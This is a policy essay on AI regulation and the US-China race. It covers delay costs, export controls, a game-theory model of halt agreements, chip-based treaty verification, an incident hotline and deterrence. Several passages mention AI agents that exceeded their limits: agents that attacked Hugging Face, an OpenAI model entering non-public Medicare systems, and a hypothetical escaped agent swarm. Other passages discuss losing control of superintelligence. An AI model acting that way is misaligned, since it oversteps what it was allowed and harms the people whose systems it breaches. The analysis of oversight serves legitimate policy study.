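If the system would save 100,000 lives a year and the catastrophe would kill 10 million people, a one-year delay is justified only if it reduces the probability of catastrophe by at least 1 percentage point. A five-year delay has to reduce it by at least 5 points. If the system would save only 1,000 lives a year, a reduction of a hundredth of a point is enough to justify a one-year delay.

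Now suppose that the harm starts small and the regulator can stop it after 10,000 deaths. The same one-year delay would result in 100,000 deaths that the system would have prevented, and would avert at most 10,000, so no evidence of danger could justify it. The case for early use is therefore strong for driverless cars, because a regulator can count the crashes and suspend the fleet, but much weaker for a model that could be stolen, because nobody could recall the copy. As the earlier waiting model also implied, a delay of any length is not justified if nobody learns anything from it and it prevents no harm.

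A government controls T more directly than any other quantity in the formula, but it may not control it well. Bostrom warns that a brief moratorium could become a permanent ban without anyone choosing one. To prevent this, legislators could make the restriction lapse unless they voted to renew it, but the companies would then have some reason to wait out the delay instead of using it to produce the evidence.

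## Would restriction at home hand the lead to China or other rivals?

A government can impose the same delay on all its own companies, but not on companies abroad. Opponents of restriction argue that rivals, above all China, will not stop, that whoever leads in AI will gain lasting power, and that if one country holds back, the danger will therefore just move to a place where that country has no say over it. Their conclusion depends on all three claims, and each is only partly true.

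### How far behind China is

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI capabilities, finds that since 2023 every model at the frontier has been American and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. The US government's testing centre, CAISI, found a similar gap in April 2026 when it tested DeepSeek V4, the most capable Chinese model it had assessed until then. It put the model eight months behind the US frontier (Digital Watch, *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*).

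In July, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which beat Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at coding the visible parts of websites. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) describes the shock in Silicon Valley, but its headline went too far. A week later, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They had Kimi K3 attack a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. It completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, while the best American models completed 28.5. In a separate set of 41 tasks, it never managed the most serious kind of break-in, which the best American models achieved 20 times on average.

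The gap in hacking ability between open-weight models, which anyone can download, and closed ones has still narrowed. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, reports that the UK institute found the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones this year, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025.

Some measures make the gap look tiny. Caixin Global (2026) reports that Stanford University's AI Index put the difference between the top American and Chinese models at 2.7%, and *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned China Daily, put it at about 3% in October. These figures are compatible with the others. If the leading models' scores on a test rise by half a point a month, a model that scores 3 points lower is six months behind. Months are the more useful unit for the race argument because they indicate roughly how long a country could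 wait before a rival caught up.

### What export controls add

The size of the gap depends partly on American policy. The most advanced AI chip that Chinese companies can buy under licence is the H200, which is not Nvidia's best. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department tightened the rules again on November 16. The new rules also cover chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power.

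Chinese companies are reporting delays as US chip controls tighten. Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases but expects 12 or more if it loses all its overseas computing (The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, 2026). Tencent has postponed its next model, and Alibaba expects its cloud business to grow more slowly before recovering in 2028 (EconoTimes, *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten*, 2026). Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, estimates that Chinese models could end up as much as nine months behind. That is only slightly more than the average gap since 2023, so the controls may mostly reverse the recent narrowing.

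American officials also want to stop distillation, the training of one model on another's answers. The US science adviser, Michael Kratsios, has accused Moonshot of doing this with Anthropic's technology, The Decoder reports. If the accusation is right, some of China's speed comes from training on American models. During an American halt, Chinese companies could catch up with the models already on sale, but they would then have no newer American models to train on and would probably advance more slowly.

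Over time, the controls could weaken American influence. Experts quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China’s AI Labs* (2026) say that the shortage gives Beijing more reason to develop its own chips. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent thinks China is probably many years behind in chip development. But if China succeeds, Washington will no longer be able to slow Chinese AI by refusing a licence.

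### Would China keep going?

China would probably not stop just because the United States did, but it already restricts what its companies can release. Since August 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator, before offering the Chinese public a chatbot or similar service that could influence public opinion. A 2024 technical standard sets out the tests. The company must sample at least 1,000 questions and show that at least 90% of the answers are acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of questions from a separate list of those it ought to refuse. No American law requires companies to get similar approval before releasing a chatbot.

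The Chinese review mainly covers a model's public output. Many of the risks on its list are political, such as content that undermines state power. A 90% pass rate is no use against a danger where one failure could be a disaster. Research and internal use are exempt, so the review would not cover the training of a stronger model or an incident like the attack by OpenAI's agents, which happened during internal testing. China does regulate AI, but these rules are not evidence that it would pause.

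At a summit in Shenzhen on November 19, President Xi Jinping urged the United States and China to work together on AI safety and keep the technology under human control, while President Trump opposed global rules (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)). Such statements are easy to make, and a country that is behind benefits from proposing coordination. Still, the case against an international agreement depends on the claim that China will never agree to a limit, which is much less certain than the claim that China will not stop first.

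### Does a lead bring lasting power?

A seven-month lead in ordinary software would bring some extra sales. People who expect more from an AI lead usually base their view on recursive self-improvement, which might let the leading country extend its lead every month until it could break into its rivals' networks at will or design weapons they can't match. In that case, even a short delay could decide who wins.

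So far, the American lead has not grown that way. A lead can also shrink when spies steal a model, companies distil it, or researchers change jobs. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, but this did not give it lasting control over the Soviet Union.

A lead also brings power only if the leader controls the system. The rapid self-improvement that could make a lead permanent could also happen too fast for anyone to check the results, which is why Amodei wants to slow it. There is a strong reason to race if you expect the first superintelligence to obey its builders, but if you think it probably won't, you should not care much which country loses control of it first.

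### Does restraint only move the danger?

Suppose that American development has a 2% chance of causing a global disaster and Chinese development, being less careful, has a 5% chance. If the first country to succeed can stop everyone else, only the winner's risk counts, and an American halt raises the risk from 2% to 5%. But if both countries would get there anyway and the risks are independent, the combined risk without a halt is

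1 − (0.98 × 0.95) = 6.9%

and an American halt reduces it to 5%. Restraint moves the danger without reducing it only if the total is fixed, and here it isn't. A halt may also postpone the danger, since the country that carries on is the one further behind.

The example assumed that American companies are more careful, and there is some evidence for this. Kimi K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting cyberattacks during the government tests, while the leading American companies sell their models with protections against this. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face were American. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that an OpenAI model also entered non-public parts of a statistics service run by Australia's Medicare during an internal exercise in June. The danger to Australians in that case came from a company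 in California, though OpenAI found no evidence that the model reached individual patients' records.

### Restricting a use and halting training

Most of the restrictions in earlier sections have little to do with this race. If an American court replaces a secret bail algorithm with a points table, no Chinese company gets a better model. The same is true of requiring a person to review an AI system's decisions on benefits, or requiring a driverless car to have a verified braking system. These rules may cost companies some revenue they would have spent on training. But governments that cite the race to oppose these rules usually can't explain how a rival would gain, though they should be able to.

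Even the United States and China accept some limits on how AI is used. Bessent says that Trump and Xi agreed in November that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. The promise is hard to check because software that recommends a target could also choose it. But if both sides keep the promise, neither is worse off, and each has less reason to fear a sudden attack.

A halt to frontier training is different because it directly shortens the lead. If every American company copied Anthropic's six-week delay, a rival seven months behind that kept its pace would close about a fifth of the gap. A one-year halt would put that rival five months ahead, if it could keep its pace without a leader to follow.

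Limits on release fall somewhere between limits on training and limits on use, because the developer loses customers but the country keeps the capability. The main exception among limits on use is AI research. A rule that stops companies from using their newest model to build the next one slows frontier development about as directly as a limit on training does.

### A game with two countries

Two countries can both prefer a mutual halt and still end up racing. Suppose each chooses whether to hold back or race. The table gives the payoffs for each outcome, with country A's first.

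| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. So A does better by racing, whatever B does, and the same is true of B. They end up with 1 each, although they could have had 3 each if both had held back.

Now suppose they agree to hold back, and a country that cheats is caught with probability v. The other country answers by racing too, so the cheater gets 1 if caught and 4 if not. On average, cheating pays

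4(1 − v) + 1v = 4 − 3v

Keeping the agreement yields 3, which is better than breaking it if v, the chance that inspectors catch a violation in time, is greater than one third. Inspectors therefore don't need to catch every violation, but they do need to catch enough of them early enough. If a secret project can win within six months and the inspectors need a year to find it, v is effectively zero.

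Inspection doesn't get an agreement started, though. If both countries are already racing, stopping alone lowers a country's payoff from 1 to 0, however good the inspectors are. Joint racing therefore remains stable too, so the two countries have to stop together.

An agreement to restrict AI deters a rival from cheating only if the probability of detection, v, is high enough. It must exceed what the rival gains by cheating undetected instead of complying, divided by the difference between its payoffs from cheating undetected and from being caught. Nobody can measure these payoffs.

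| Change to the payoffs | Chance of detection needed |
|---|---|
| None | 33% |
| Racing alone is worth 10, because the winner dominates | 78% |
| Joint racing is worth −5, because it often ends in disaster | 11% |
| Racing alone is worth 2, because the winner may lose control | None |

People often disagree about a treaty because they disagree about these numbers. A government that expects the winner to dominate will want nearly perfect inspections, while one that mostly fears losing control can accept much less reliable ones. With the third row's numbers, a country would do better to stop even if its rival continued, but only if the rival's disaster couldn't reach it.

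False alarms make agreements harder to keep. Suppose inspectors wrongly accuse an honest country with probability f, and the agreement then collapses into a race. An honest country's expected payoff is then 3 − 2f, so v has to exceed (1 + 2f)/3. If one honest country in five is wrongly accused, the threshold rises from 33% to 47%.

### How inspectors could check an agreement

Large training runs need many advanced chips, which few factories can make, and the data centres that house them are hard to hide. An international agreement could therefore start by monitoring chips and data centres. *Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a system in which an international body would keep a register of chip factories, AI chips and data centres, and track chips from the factory onwards. Inspectors would compare the register with what they find on site. National intelligence agencies would look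 for secret stockpiles, as they do for nuclear weapons.

Rivals have accepted intrusive inspections before. Under a 1987 treaty on nuclear missiles, American inspectors spent 13 years at the gates of a Soviet, and later Russian, missile factory in Votkinsk, checking what came out.

Counting a country's chips shows how much computing power it has, but not how it uses them. To check how chips are used, Aarne and Petrie propose adding a second processor to each AI chip and sealing both in a case that disables the device if someone opens it. The processor could certify what the chip had done, for example that a training run had stayed below an agreed size. In a stricter version, it would block any job that broke the rules.

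Each country would worry that the other had built in a secret way round this. One answer is to pass everything through two processors, one from each side, and lock the device if their outputs differ. Another is for each country to build the sealed case around the chips that its rival uses.

Inspectors would also take apart a random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in 1,000. If a country slips n doctored devices into production, the chance that the sample includes at least one is 1 − 0.999ⁿ.

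| Doctored devices | Chance that inspectors sample at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 10% |
| 405 | 33% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 3,000 | 95% |

If inspectors always recognise a doctored device, sampling alone passes the game's one-third threshold once a little over 400 devices are doctored. A secret frontier training run would need far more. But smuggling a finished model out of the system might take only one compromised device, which sampling would almost never catch. The method is therefore much better suited to enforcing limits on training than limits on who has a model or how they use it.

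Most of the technology for verifying an agreement is not ready. No sealed processor exists that both governments trust. Aarne and Petrie think that existing commercial security chips probably have important weaknesses, and nobody can check a physical seal as rigorously as software. Data centres are already full of chips without such a device, which inspectors would have to register and monitor separately. The two sides would also have to keep renegotiating which chips count, because better methods let weaker chips do more. Aarne and Petrie expect that a basic version of the device could spread fairly quickly but that a very reliable one would take longer. A first agreement would therefore have to rely on registers and inspectors' visits, so it could cover only very large projects.

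Countries outside the agreement are a smaller problem for training than for models that already exist, since few of them have enough chips to train their own. Epoch AI found that in early 2026 the best open-weight models were only about four months behind the best closed ones, and inspectors cannot count the copies of an open-weight model.

### The incident hotline

At a summit in Washington in September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents and to hold regular talks on the technology's risks and benefits. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that both governments confirmed this, though the summit produced no major breakthroughs. The White House calls the talks a "Super Intelligence" dialogue, while the Chinese statement quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) uses only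 the term "AI".

*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted at the time that nobody had explained which incidents would count. By mid-November, the governments still had not said publicly who would staff the channel, what they would have to report or what should happen after a warning. EconoTimes cites Christopher LaRoche, who fears that without shared criteria one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

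A working hotline could prevent that mistake. If a swarm of American AI agents escaped during a test and broke into a Chinese company's systems, a quick call might persuade Beijing that nobody had ordered the break-in. In the game, this lowers f, the rate of false alarms. It has very little effect on v, because a government that was secretly breaking an agreement would not call to report it.

The talks might eventually do more. Before the November summit, Bessent expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). Inspectors can't enforce a limit that the two countries measure differently, so agreeing on tests would be a useful start even if neither government wants a limit yet.

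### Four strategies

The Trump administration wants to keep the American lead in AI. Bessent calls that lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers already use, and Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve it. The strongest argument for keeping the lead is Londoño's point that defenders need the best models. The administration does make narrow deals, such as the hotline and the promise about military decisions. But if China reasons the same way, both countries race and each gets a payoff of 1.

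Amodei would combine export controls with coordination. He argues that pacing need not sacrifice the American lead, and the controls make that plausible, because a country that is a year ahead can wait three months and still lead. But China may see an agreement on these terms as a way of keeping it permanently behind. It would then have more reason to build its own chips, possibly in factories that no foreign inspector may enter. The controls would be easier to defend if the United States said what China could do to have them relaxed.

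Sanders and Casar would ban superintelligence at home and make it American policy to prevent it everywhere, through international agreements, coordination with allies and export controls. The domestic ban would apply whether or not China agreed to one. With the payoffs in the first table, this looks like choosing 0 over 1. Supporters of the ban can answer that the table is wrong, because a race to a system that nobody controls is worth far less than 1 to anybody, and because a country that has stopped is more convincing when it asks others to stop. That answer is good if the danger is as great as they think, but weak if a rival can build a superintelligence and keep control of it.

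Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose deterrence in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They expect that a country that saw a rival about to dominate through AI would sabotage the rival's project, first with cyberattacks on its training runs and, if those failed, perhaps with physical attacks on its data centres. They expect this threat to deter both countries from trying to dominate. They call this arrangement mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

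Deterrence can work without trust, but countries must still be able to detect cheating. If sabotage leaves a cheater with −2 instead of 1, the agreement in the game holds once v exceeds one sixth. However, a false alarm now lowers an honest country's payoff by 5 instead of 2, and it could start a war. A nuclear launch is also much easier to recognise than a training run that is about to produce a decisive advantage. Software progress can happen in a building that looks the same from one month to the next, so a nervous government might strike too early or too late.

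### The dispute over cryptography

A smaller dispute in December 2026 raised the same problem. The US National Security Agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency, according to Digg's summary of a New York Times report. The companies had told the government about weaknesses they had found, which they say pose no immediate threat to the public. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published on December 5, announced no pause. In it, the companies said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks.

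The request is understandable, because attackers can use a published weakness at once, while banks and hospitals may need years to replace an encryption method. Shafi Goldwasser, a leading cryptographer, also wants careful disclosure. But she opposes slowing the research, because no one can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, 2026).

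The race argument is strongest here. The weakness exists whether or not Americans study it. If Chinese models are seven months behind in this field too, one of them might find by next summer what an American model has found now, and a pause would waste time that defenders need to develop replacements. Temporarily keeping the details secret is much easier to justify than stopping the work.

The NSA also has a conflict of interest, because it both protects American communications and breaks into other people's. Aarne and Petrie mention the long-standing suspicion that it deliberately weakened an encryption standard called Dual_EC_DRBG. That suspicion would matter in any negotiation over sealed chips, which would use cryptography to sign their records. China is unlikely to accept those records as evidence if it thinks the NSA can forge them.
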